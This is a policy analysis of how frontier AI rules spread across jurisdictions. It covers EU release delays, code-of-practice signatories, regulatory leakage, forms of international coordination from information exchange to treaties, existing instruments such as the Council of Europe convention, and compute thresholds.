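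In their model, a company first decides whether the EU market is worth staying in. If it stays, it has to build a version that complies with EU rules, and the remaining choice is what to sell elsewhere. Let R be its revenue outside the EU from the EU version, and V the running cost of compliance there, such as extra staff for human oversight. R′ and V′ are the same amounts for a separate, laxer version. F is the fixed cost of making that version comply with other countries' rules, and D is the cost of duplication, meaning the cost of building and maintaining two products. The company sells the EU version everywhere if

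R − V > R′ − V′ − F − D,

or, rearranged, if

F + D > (R′ − R) + (V − V′).

A developer will therefore sell only the strict version if keeping two versions would cost more than the lost sales and extra running costs of selling just one. In an invented example, selling only the strict version would lose a developer $200 million a year in sales outside the EU and add $50 million in running costs, a total of $250 million. The developer would accept that loss if a laxer version needed its own training run at $500 million a year, but would sell both versions if the laxer one only needed a filter switched off, at $5 million.

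Siegmann and Anderljung use the term "early forking" for splitting a product into EU and non-EU versions near the start of development. A rule about training data may force a company to train a second model, while a rule that a chatbot must identify itself requires only a line of text shown to EU visitors. Tesla reduced Autopilot's functions in Europe with a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

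### Bradford's conditions applied to frontier models

Bradford lists five conditions for a Brussels effect: a large market, regulators with the capacity to write and enforce good rules, stringent standards, buyers and sellers who can't easily escape, and products that are costly to split into versions.

The EU market is large enough to keep most developers in it. Siegmann and Anderljung put its share of the global AI market at no less than 15%, and some of the estimates they cite are above 20%. But the roughly 80% of the market outside the EU weakens the Brussels effect, because a large outside market makes it more worthwhile for developers to build a separate version of their products for it.

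Regulatory capacity is the most doubtful condition, given the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, suggests that companies may carry EU rules abroad even when enforcement is thin. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, were unresolved. Yet a 2019 study found that 58% of popular websites offered American users both the right to erase their data and the right to take it elsewhere.

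The EU can fine a frontier developer far more than California can. But the EU can only export rules that other places lack, and California's law also requires a safety framework. CSIS finds that US states and other countries broadly agree on frontier rules but differ on definitions and scope. A developer that uses a single framework worldwide may therefore be complying with California law as much as EU law.

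Few people would leave the EU to get a better chatbot, so consumer demand there is fairly inelastic. Business customers can move some operations, and developers can launch elsewhere first, as Siegmann and Anderljung expected some to do. Outside the EU, a compliant model competes with models that don't meet EU rules. It may lose customers if compliance makes it slower or more expensive, or gain customers who see compliance as a sign of quality.

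Frontier models only partly meet the remaining condition, that it must be costly to make different versions of a product for different markets. Training is so expensive that no developer wants to do it twice for regulatory reasons. The EU's duties to document a model and assess its risks mostly concern the one model that the developer sells everywhere, and much of that work automatically applies in other countries. Filters, age checks, labels and features such as image input are much cheaper to vary by country. The conditions therefore favour a worldwide effect on risk assessment and testing, but a weaker one on the safeguards that users encounter.

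Even a company that wants a single standard may need more than one set of paperwork. In *Patchwork vs Framework*, Bowen and Lölfing conclude that one compliance process can't satisfy both EU and US requirements. The EU requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale, while US state laws mostly apply afterwards. The paper describes companies that start from EU law and add American duties, others that do the reverse, and others that decide system by system. Of the three state laws it compares, Colorado's was the most like the EU's, and in May 2026 the state's legislature voted to replace it with a much narrower one.

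### Products that reached the EU late or not at all

Withholding models is the best-documented response to strict rules. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. In the EU, 11% were released later than in the US or not at all, and in the UK, 7% were. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became less common over time, and there were none among publicly released models in the first five months of 2026.

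Most of the delays were short or affected models that were not the best available. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model on a widely used capability index. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, although developers there could build on the model from the first day.

GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 EU and UK cases mainly to regulation, above all to data protection law and its treatment of training on personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delays. However, the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later (Figueiredo, 2026).

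The EU had more delays than the UK, even though the UK kept much the same data protection law after leaving the EU. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. An official judging the gap between the two regimes would have missed this difference by comparing only the legal texts.

Individual cases show how much the length of the delay and the reasons given can vary:

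- **Meta's Llama models.** In July 2024, Meta said it would keep its coming multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, out of the EU because of "unpredictable" regulation, as AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024) reported. In April 2025 it released Llama 4 everywhere except Europe, according to TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts*.
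- **Meta's chatbots and Google's AI Overviews.** Meta's chatbots reached WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram users in the EU 18 months after the US. AI Overviews, the generated answers above Google's search results, arrived nine months late, and at first in only eight member states.
- **Apple Intelligence.** Apple launched this set of AI features in the US in October 2024 and in the EU in April 2025, as told by Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.
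- **Siri AI.** On 8 June 2026, Apple said its new assistant would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU, and gave no date. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals equal access.

The dispute over Siri's delayed EU rollout shows how hard it is to establish the cause of a delay. Apple (2026) says it designed an intermediary that would let rival assistants use the same features safely, and offered to introduce it over 18 months, but the Commission refused. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports a Commission spokesman's reply that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the law stopped it from launching. Techopedia's *European Union Delays Make Siri AI Ground Zero* notes that the two sides were holding talks in early July, which Reuters called "constructive".

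Many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. This matters for GovAI's figures too, because its researchers inferred causes from public sources, and companies gain from publicly blaming regulators. Withholding products can also pressure a strict regime to relax its rules. Markeviciute (2026), in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, reports that the European Parliament is considering easing data rules for AI developers. The consumer group BEUC and the privacy group noyb reply that developers should build products that respect their customers' safety and privacy.

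US export controls caused a major interruption in 2026 when, as GovAI notes, they led Anthropic to pull its Fable and Mythos models. Euronews reported the halt in June in *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) and followed up in September with *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). An official who saw only that a model was missing from the European market could easily have blamed the EU rather than the US.

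### Who signed the EU code of practice

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is weak evidence that a developer will carry the EU standard abroad, because the developer promises to follow the code for EU purposes. Signing does show which developers accept the standard. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories and one partial one.

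| Position | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed in full | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 14 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | All Chinese developers |

xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused this code but signed the later one on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission. Companies evidently judge each set of duties separately, so an official should ask which EU rules a developer accepts, and only later whether it keeps its word.

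### One framework for all markets, and models that cross every border

Frontier developers tend to have one main safety policy for all markets. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. None is limited to one country. All three predate the EU's duties for general-purpose models by more than a year, so the Brussels effect can't be the main explanation. Despite having a global policy, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 shortly before the law took effect.

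Privacy policies give a clearer example of EU influence. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that model providers still used the GDPR's terminology, but that only Mistral, a French company, explicitly referred to the AI Act, in a supplementary document. This is weak evidence that the AI Act has little influence, because companies use privacy policies to respond to privacy laws, and most of the AI Act's effects should appear in test reports and technical documents.

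Withholding a model from a strict market, or releasing a separate version there, is less effective when the model's weights are open. Meta's licence for its multimodal Llama 3.2 models denies rights to individuals and companies based in the EU, though people there may use products that others build with the models. The restriction deters a French bank with a legal department but would not deter the Russian network CopyCop. Silicon UK's *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model* pointed out that European companies would lose a model that others could use under an open licence. A strict market can therefore lose the benefits of an open model while remaining exposed to its misuse.

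Strict standards also spread abroad through downloadable model weights. If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data to comply with one country's rules, everyone who downloads the model gets the safer version. But users can remove some safeguards or choose a different model, including one from a developer that never faced the strict rules.

### How much work moves

Tshilidzi Marwala argues in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to countries with laxer rules. This is plausible, but he names no developer that has done so. In older industries, researchers have measured how companies respond to stricter rules.

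In *US Environmental Regulation and FDI* (2010), Rema Hanna studied how American multinationals responded to stricter clean-air law between 1966 and 1999. The law led regulated companies to increase their foreign assets by 5.3% and their foreign output by 9%. Heavily regulated companies did not favour developing countries, as they might have if they were simply seeking the laxest rules. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico from 1977 to 1986. They estimate that, for the average industry, regulatory costs raised net imports by an amount equal to about 10% of the total growth in trade.

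These effects are real but modest, and they carry over to only some AI rules. Clean-air law applies where a factory stands, so a company can escape it by moving the factory and still sell its goods at home. The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer trained them, so moving a laboratory from Paris to Dubai does little to escape it. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover even models that a company never releases. The pollution studies are a better guide to rules on research or training itself. Siegmann and Anderljung would expect some research to leave the EU if the EU regulated it directly.

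The estimate from bank regulation is larger. Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek, in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), used the fact that British regulators set a different capital requirement for each bank. When a requirement rose, regulated banks lent less, but branches of foreign banks, which were exempt, lent more, offsetting about a third of the initial reduction.

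Applying a one-third leak to the five developers gives a rough idea of its effect. The four countries' rules cut their developers' yearly chances of a catastrophic release by 1.5 percentage points each, or six points in total. If a third of that reappears in the fifth country, its developer's chance rises from 2% to 4%, and the joint risk is 5.9%, compared with 3.9% without any leak and 9.6% before the rules. The earlier illustration, in which the fifth developer's chance reached 6%, corresponds to a leak of two-thirds, twice what the banking study found.

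The 5.9% figure comes from applying a calculation about lending to catastrophes, so it should not be treated as a forecast. The foreign branches were already in Britain and could serve the same borrowers immediately, whereas a frontier developer needs chips, power and specialised staff. A third may therefore be too high for training, though it may be too low for customers who can switch to a downloadable model the same afternoon.

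### Compliance cost and added risk

Compliance costs give companies a reason to avoid strict rules, but they don't show that companies which avoid them build more dangerous products. Siegmann and Anderljung put the cost of EU rules at up to 17% of the investment in a high-risk AI system. They also cite a survey in which 68% of American companies expected to spend between $1 million and $10 million on GDPR compliance. Both figures are forecasts, and they measure spending rather than safety. A company may spend millions on duplicate forms without changing its model, or skip one inexpensive test that would have caught a serious flaw.

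Banking researchers have come closer to measuring added risk. *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play*, by Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell (2013), analyses lending by 155 banks in 16 countries. Tighter limits on banks' activities at home were associated with laxer lending standards abroad. Higher capital requirements were too, but to a lesser degree. The effect was stronger where home supervision was less efficient. The similar concern in AI is that a developer that sells different versions might put weaker safeguards on those it sells abroad. GovAI's data can't show whether this happens, because they record whether a model became available, not whether it had the same safeguards.

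Testers could check whether a developer applies one country's strict rule abroad by sending the same dangerous requests on the same day through accounts in that country and another, then comparing how often the model complies. A difference would be direct evidence of added risk if testers repeat the requests enough to rule out chance. Equal refusal rates would not prove that the strict rule had spread, since the developer might have behaved that way without it.

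### Signs of each response

| Developer's response | Signs to watch for | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the work | Training teams, computing contracts or internal-only models shift to a laxer country soon after a rule is announced | Cheaper power, subsidies or access to chips |
| Withholds the product | Launch notices or licences exclude a country; developers there get access but the public does not | Export controls, limited computing capacity, missing language support or a dispute under another law |
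| Sells a weaker version in the lax market | Filters, default settings or refusal rates depend on the user's location | A staggered update, or local rules on content |
| Applies the strict standard everywhere | Safety documents have no territorial limit, and tests required in one country appear in reports elsewhere | A policy older than the rule, or a similar law in another country |

All these signs are easier to interpret with a record of what developers did before a rule took effect. Officials still have time to make one for New York's RAISE Act and for the EU's duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, since neither applies yet. The record should also cover a few countries that aren't changing their rules. If a developer's refusal rates rise equally in New York, Tokyo and São Paulo, it may be applying the new law's requirements abroad, or it may just have improved its model. Officials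 can look for the reason in its release notes and test reports.

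## Choosing a form of coordination, from information exchange to treaty

Companies follow some strict rules abroad even where they aren't required to. Where they don't, governments have to connect their regimes deliberately. The commitment can be small, such as two regulators exchanging test results, or large, such as twenty states signing a treaty and letting a court interpret it. A treaty can't make up for missing tests, staff or standards, even if it looks more serious than an information exchange. A government that spends years negotiating one may have needed only the test results.

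### Six forms, from least to most demanding

Information exchange is the least demanding form of coordination. Two authorities tell each other what they have found, such as a way around a model's safeguards. Each needs findings worth sharing, a named person to receive the other's findings, and legal permission to pass on what companies supplied in confidence. If these are in place, officials can write a memorandum within weeks. Secrecy rules can block the exchange, as the nondisclosure terms of the American federal framework may. It also fails when one side only receives information, or when either side quietly stops sharing.

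A shared vocabulary lets officials check that they are discussing the same thing. In November 2023 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised its definition of an AI system, and the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty both use nearly the same words. This form of coordination requires little more than a willingness to redraft. The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, about eight months after setting up an expert group. Without coordination, definitions diverge even within one country. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 13 American states had issued executive orders on AI by January 2025, without a consistent definition of it. It is worse when governments use the same word for opposite practices, as the EU and China do with "fairness".

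A crosswalk matches the requirements of one framework to those of another, so both sides need written frameworks of comparable detail. The American AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023, and a crosswalk between it and Singapore's AI Verify followed that October. But a crosswalk may pair two requirements for "testing" when one means an afternoon's work and the other means a month of experts attacking the system. It also goes out of date when either side revises its framework, and no regulator has to accept it.

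A common technical standard gives both sides a written method, for example for assessing a model's risks, that each country's law can refer to. To write one, they need experts to send to the drafting committees and enough agreement on good practice. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to produce a standard, which is a long time in frontier AI. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards to support the AI Act, with a deadline of April 2025, which they missed. Faveri and colleagues point to a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and say that companies don't know which to follow. Roberts and colleagues say that companies have the least to gain from stringent protections, which is a reason to worry when they help write the standards.

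A government grants equivalence when it finds that another's rules reach the same result as its own. In mutual recognition, each government accepts the other's approvals or test results. Both require competent assessors in the other country and a good deal of trust in them. The EU took two years to find Japan's data protection equivalent to its own, finishing in January 2019. The EU's highest court annulled two such findings for the United States, in 2015 and 2020, over American surveillance. Few governments yet have an assessment of frontier models that another could accept.

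A binding treaty commits a state under international law, so a change of government doesn't by itself end the commitment. It needs agreement on the problem, a text that each country can ratify, and a way to verify compliance if it restrains anyone. The Council of Europe took from April 2022 to May 2024 to write its AI treaty, and ratification is taking longer. A treaty can fail because too few states ratify it, or because the wording that persuaded states to join requires nothing new of them.

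The order is approximate, since a vague treaty can require less of a government than a recognition agreement that makes it rely on foreign laboratories. Faveri and colleagues treat harmonisation and interoperability as essentially one concept, because both simplify the rules that companies face. The two are very different for a government, because harmonisation may require a new law, while a crosswalk requires only a published table.

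### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international arrangements on three dimensions. Obligation means a commitment legally binds the state. Precision means the rule states unambiguously what conduct it requires. Delegation means third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and possibly make further rules.

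The three dimensions can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not legally binding. The World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on intellectual property is high on all three dimensions. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two of the paper's five authors, elsewhere call an arrangement soft if it is weak on any dimension, so even a binding treaty can be soft.

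A vague rule can work well if a strong institution interprets it. The founding treaty of the European Economic Community banned agreements that distort competition without listing them all, and court rulings and regulations gradually made the ban precise. Without such an institution, states interpret vague rules for themselves, often in their own favour. Negotiators who can't agree on a court therefore need a more precise text, but precise texts on AI quickly become outdated.

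A precise rule is also not necessarily a strict one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, while a "drive slowly" sign may bring them down to 40. Similarly, a precise testing rule that every developer already meets may achieve less than a vague duty that worries some of them. States also soften binding duties by including withdrawal clauses. Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. A treaty on frontier AI would probably need a similar clause to attract the states that matter most.

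The table applies the three dimensions to the six forms. The times are rough and come mostly from the examples above.

| Form | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information exchange | None or low | Low | None | Weeks to months |
| Shared vocabulary | None | Medium | None | Under a year |
| Crosswalk | None | Medium to high | None | Months, once both frameworks exist |
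| Common technical standard | None until a law or contract refers to it | High | A standards body drafts; outside auditors may certify | About three years |
| Equivalence or mutual recognition | Equivalence low, recognition high | High | Each side relies on the other's assessors | Two years or more |
| Binding treaty | High once in force | Low to high | None, or as much as a court | Two years to negotiate, often longer to ratify |

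Governments don't have to settle on the final form at the start. The ozone regime began in 1985 with a binding but vague convention. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added precise rules, and its members later created a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. Regimes can also become looser, and Abbott and colleagues cite the change from fixed to floating exchange rates.

### When hard and soft law help or hinder each other

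Hard law makes promises more credible and easier to enforce, but governments bargain over it fiercely and struggle to change it. Soft law takes less time and effort to negotiate and is easier to revise. Scholars have long observed that each can help the other. A voluntary text can prepare the way for a binding one, as happened with the ozone layer and with bribery of foreign officials, or it can fill in a binding law's details, as the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does for the AI Act. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) argue that governments also use each to undermine the other, and that two conditions make this likely.

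Distributive conflict arises when governments disagree over a rule because it would make some of them better off at the expense of others. A regime complex is a set of bodies with overlapping mandates and none in charge. A government that loses out under a rule can seldom change it within a single body, because most international organisations decide by consensus and any state that likes the rule can block a change. It therefore has a reason to undermine the rule by taking the matter to another body or founding one. When distributive conflict is low, hard and soft law usually support each other, though overlapping bodies may still get in each other's way.

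The clearest case is the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which writes voluntary international food standards. For years, its meetings were quiet gatherings of food-safety experts. In 1995, a new WTO agreement gave the standards legal weight, because countries that followed them were presumed to comply with trade law. That year, the US forced a vote on standards for five cattle growth hormones and won 33 to 29, with seven abstentions. It then brought a WTO complaint against the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef. Governments started sending diplomats and trade officials to Codex alongside the scientists. On one committee, their number rose from ten in 1992 to 41 in 2001. Bargaining often replaced technical discussion, and talks on genetically modified food ended in deadlock.

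Soft law can also weaken hard law. The EU wanted to protect its film industry from WTO trade rules, so it turned to forums where it had more support. A European declaration on cultural diversity in 2000 led to a UNESCO declaration in 2001 and a UNESCO convention in 2005. Only the US and Israel opposed the convention, which is formally binding but contains few real duties. Shaffer and Pollack think its main purpose is to give the EU something to cite against trade law. A government that disliked strict AI rules could likewise ask a forum where it had support to declare a right to develop AI freely.

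These are selected cases, mostly trade disputes between the US and the EU, so they show that hard and soft law can undercut each other but not how often they do. The parallel with AI is also incomplete, because no international court specialises in AI disputes. But WTO members must already base technical regulations on relevant international standards, with exceptions, so an ISO standard on AI could matter in a trade case as the hormone standards did.

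Britain's AI Security Institute could face the Codex problem sooner. Developers probably let it test their models partly because a bad result has no automatic legal consequence. If the EU treated the institute's findings as proof that a company had broken the AI Act, developers might send lawyers to argue about test methods, or stop providing models. The EU would do better to use British findings as leads and run its own evaluation before acting.

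An official can judge how much conflict to expect over a measure by asking who would bear the burden. A common format for incident reports takes a little work from everyone and helps them all, so it matters little whether the text is binding. Limits on releasing open-weight models would mainly burden countries whose companies depend on such releases, which would give those countries good reason to look for another forum.

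### The instruments that exist in 2026

The OECD's AI principles, which are not legally binding, call for AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights, and is transparent, secure and accountable. They also include five recommendations to governments. In 2019, leaders of the G20, which includes China, committed to principles drawn from the OECD's. By the time the OECD updated its principles in 2024, 47 jurisdictions, including the EU, had adopted them. The principles have spread beyond the OECD's members partly because they are too general to cause much conflict. Far more countries, however, have adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics.

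The G7 launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, drawing on the OECD's work. That October the G7 issued guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists 11 actions, including testing models before release and reporting publicly on their limits. In May 2024 Japan started a Friends Group for countries outside the G7 that support the process. The code is more precise than the OECD principles and deals directly with frontier developers, but no government has to enforce it. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the code.

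#### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first binding international treaty on AI and requires AI activities to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. By 23 October 2026, the convention had 21 signatories, including the US, the UK, Japan and Canada, but only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026 (Overheid.nl Treaty Database, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). China has not signed.

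The treaty will enter into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories, three of them member states, ratified during December 2026, the treaty would not apply until 1 April 2027. Roberts and colleagues predicted this delay in 2024, noting that such conventions have historically been slow to gain ratifications. They also warned that states left out of the drafting might prefer a process led by the UN.

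The Council of Europe's convention treats private companies more loosely than governments. Under Article 3, each party must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The European Commission (2025) explains that a party may either apply the convention's obligations to these companies or take other appropriate measures. Each party declares its choice. Norway chose to apply the obligations, and Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply them through the AI Act and other EU law. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* traces this difference to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe. The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly had urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies, according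 to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The convention also excludes national security and defence. According to the European Commission, it further excludes research on AI systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries governments about frontier models, such as cyber operations and risky systems that a developer uses only internally, may therefore fall partly or wholly outside the convention.

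Shaffer and Pollack cite a distinction between complying with a rule and changing behaviour because of it. The EU can comply with most of the convention by applying the AI Act, which it had already passed. In July 2026, two months after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. The convention was not in force, but even if it had been, its general wording might well have allowed the delay. For now, the convention may be most useful in countries with no AI law, and in giving its parties a basis for stricter rules. Like the ozone convention of 1985, it is binding but imprecise, and it delegates little authority. The ozone convention gained a precise protocol within two years, but only after the main powers agreed on what to do.

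#### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two bodies through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and publishes an annual report. It has 40 members, who serve until February 2029, as Minkara notes. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by vote rather than by consensus, with 117 countries in favour and the US and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The panel nevertheless includes both American and Chinese researchers, as its *Preliminary Report* (2026), published in July, shows.

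The panel is not allowed to recommend policy, which makes it easier for rivals to accept but leaves others to decide how to act on the evidence. It can still help regimes work together by giving them a common account of the facts. If South Korea and the EU disagree about whether a safeguard works, they can at least use a shared assessment to separate disagreements over evidence from disagreements over values. An annual report can't keep up with individual models, so it will be more useful for questions whose answers change slowly.

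The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, while EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026) gives more than 170. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN members, but attendance was probably somewhat lower.

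Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* lists safe and trustworthy AI, including interoperability between governance approaches, as one of the dialogue's four themes. The dialogue produced a summary by the co-chairs rather than a text negotiated by governments. The summary stressed capacity, human rights, the protection of children and international cooperation. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026) see the dialogue as a rare opportunity when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. The dialogue gives countries without AI companies a hearing, but it creates no duties, and two days is too short to compare rules in detail. A second session is due in New York in 2027.

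#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed this organisation in July 2025 and hosted the signing of its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Representatives of 29 countries signed, according to the state-run China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). The agreement provides for an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai and guided by the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". China presents it as a response to the wishes of developing countries and a way to narrow the gap in access to AI.

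These are aims rather than rules for developers. The organisation could help provide training and shared tools to countries that can't yet meet a common minimum, or its members could use it to promote their own standards against those of other bodies. Much depends on what powers and money the members give its secretariat.

| Instrument | Membership and status | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
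|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI principles | 47 jurisdictions in 2024; in use since 2019 | Low | Low | Low |
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | G7, with a wider Friends Group; in use since 2023 | None | Medium | Low |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification by 23 October 2026; not in force | High once in force | Low | Low |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts; preliminary report in July 2026 | None | Sets no rules | Medium, for assessing science only |
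| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members; first session in July 2026 | None | Low | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories in July 2026 | Depends on the agreement taking effect | Low in its stated aims | Not yet clear |

### One central body or many

Six instruments with overlapping membership raise the question of whether one organisation should do the work. Cihon, Maas and Kemp find arguments on both sides. A central body would have more political weight, avoid duplicated effort, and make it easier for small states to take part, since they can't staff a delegation for every forum. But it would be slow to set up and hard to adapt. It would also have to choose between broad membership and strict rules, because rules strict enough to achieve much put off potential members. The researchers conclude that a well-designed central body could be beneficial if it covered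 a coherent set of issues, but that locking in a bad design could be worse than fragmentation.

Roberts and colleagues call the present arrangement a "weak regime complex", in which bodies have some links but mostly work separately. They consider this fairly harmless where the problems are unrelated. For example, diplomats negotiating limits on autonomous weapons have little need to consult the people who write risk-management standards for businesses. Separate work does harm where people need one authoritative answer, as with general AI principles.

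Their remedy, stronger links between existing bodies, should work where conflict is low. Shaffer and Pollack describe a modest version, in which staff of one international organisation attend another's meetings as observers. Where conflict is high, more links can make matters worse, as happened when a link to the WTO turned Codex into a battleground. A single central body wouldn't remove the conflict either, because governments that dislike its decisions can set up a competing body.

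The choice is easier to make task by task. A definition or an incident format is useful only if everyone adopts the same one, so one body should maintain it. The OECD is a reasonable candidate for the definition of AI, since others already copy its wording. Methods for testing models improve through competition, so several bodies should keep developing them. A binding limit on dangerous development would need one set of rules and one place to settle disputes, but only for the states whose developers could break it. Other work can stay with the bodies that already do it, provided that somebody checks whether small countries can follow it all.

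### Matching the form to the two regimes

Two governments that want to connect their regimes have to start with the laws they already have. An authority with legal powers can order a company to hand over documents, but often can't accept a foreign procedure in place of its own. One without them can change its methods in a week, but may lose its access to models just as quickly. In either case, the people who implement an agreement often had no part in negotiating it, which Shaffer and Pollack cite as a common reason why international agreements change little in practice. The regulators and testers who will do the work should therefore help choose the form of coordination.

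| Pairing | Start with | Go further when | Most likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard with hard, such as the EU and South Korea | Shared definitions and a common technical standard that both laws can cite | Both have working assessors and can recognise one type of test or document; a treaty is worth the effort only if one country's lapse would endanger the others | Each law requires its own procedure and neither authority may waive it |
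| Hard with soft, such as the EU and the UK | Information exchange and a crosswalk, with the authority that has legal powers making its own decisions | The voluntary tests are well documented and have stayed stable long enough for a finding of equivalence | Companies stop cooperating, or legal consequences turn technical tests into disputes |
| Soft with soft, such as the UK and Singapore | Information exchange and shared test methods | Companies repeatedly skip one important step, which both governments can then make compulsory | General wording hides disagreement and nobody has to act |

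## Agreeing on which models and developers the rules cover

Two authorities can exchange test results or warnings about a model only if each has a way to obtain them. An authority's powers to demand documents, run tests and receive incident reports usually extend only to the models and developers its own law covers. If the EU covers a model and California doesn't, the EU can send its findings to California, but California has little to send back, and the developer has no duty to warn California. Mutual recognition is impossible in this case, because California requires no assessment that an EU one could replace. Governments therefore need to compare what their rules cover before they discuss test methods or report formats.

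### What brings a model under each regime

Most laws on frontier models start with the amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication. This amount is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

The EU's strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", which usually means models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model is this capable if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer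 can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not that its safeguards make it harmless. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) sets a threshold ten times higher, defining a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anyone who trains one must publish a short report at release and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue (including affiliates), must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue therefore does not have to publish the documents that would be most informative to other governments.

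The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) repeats California's wording almost exactly. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original New York act used the cost of computation to decide which models and developers it covered, until an amendment in March 2026 replaced those tests with the current definitions. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while California's has no express territorial limit.

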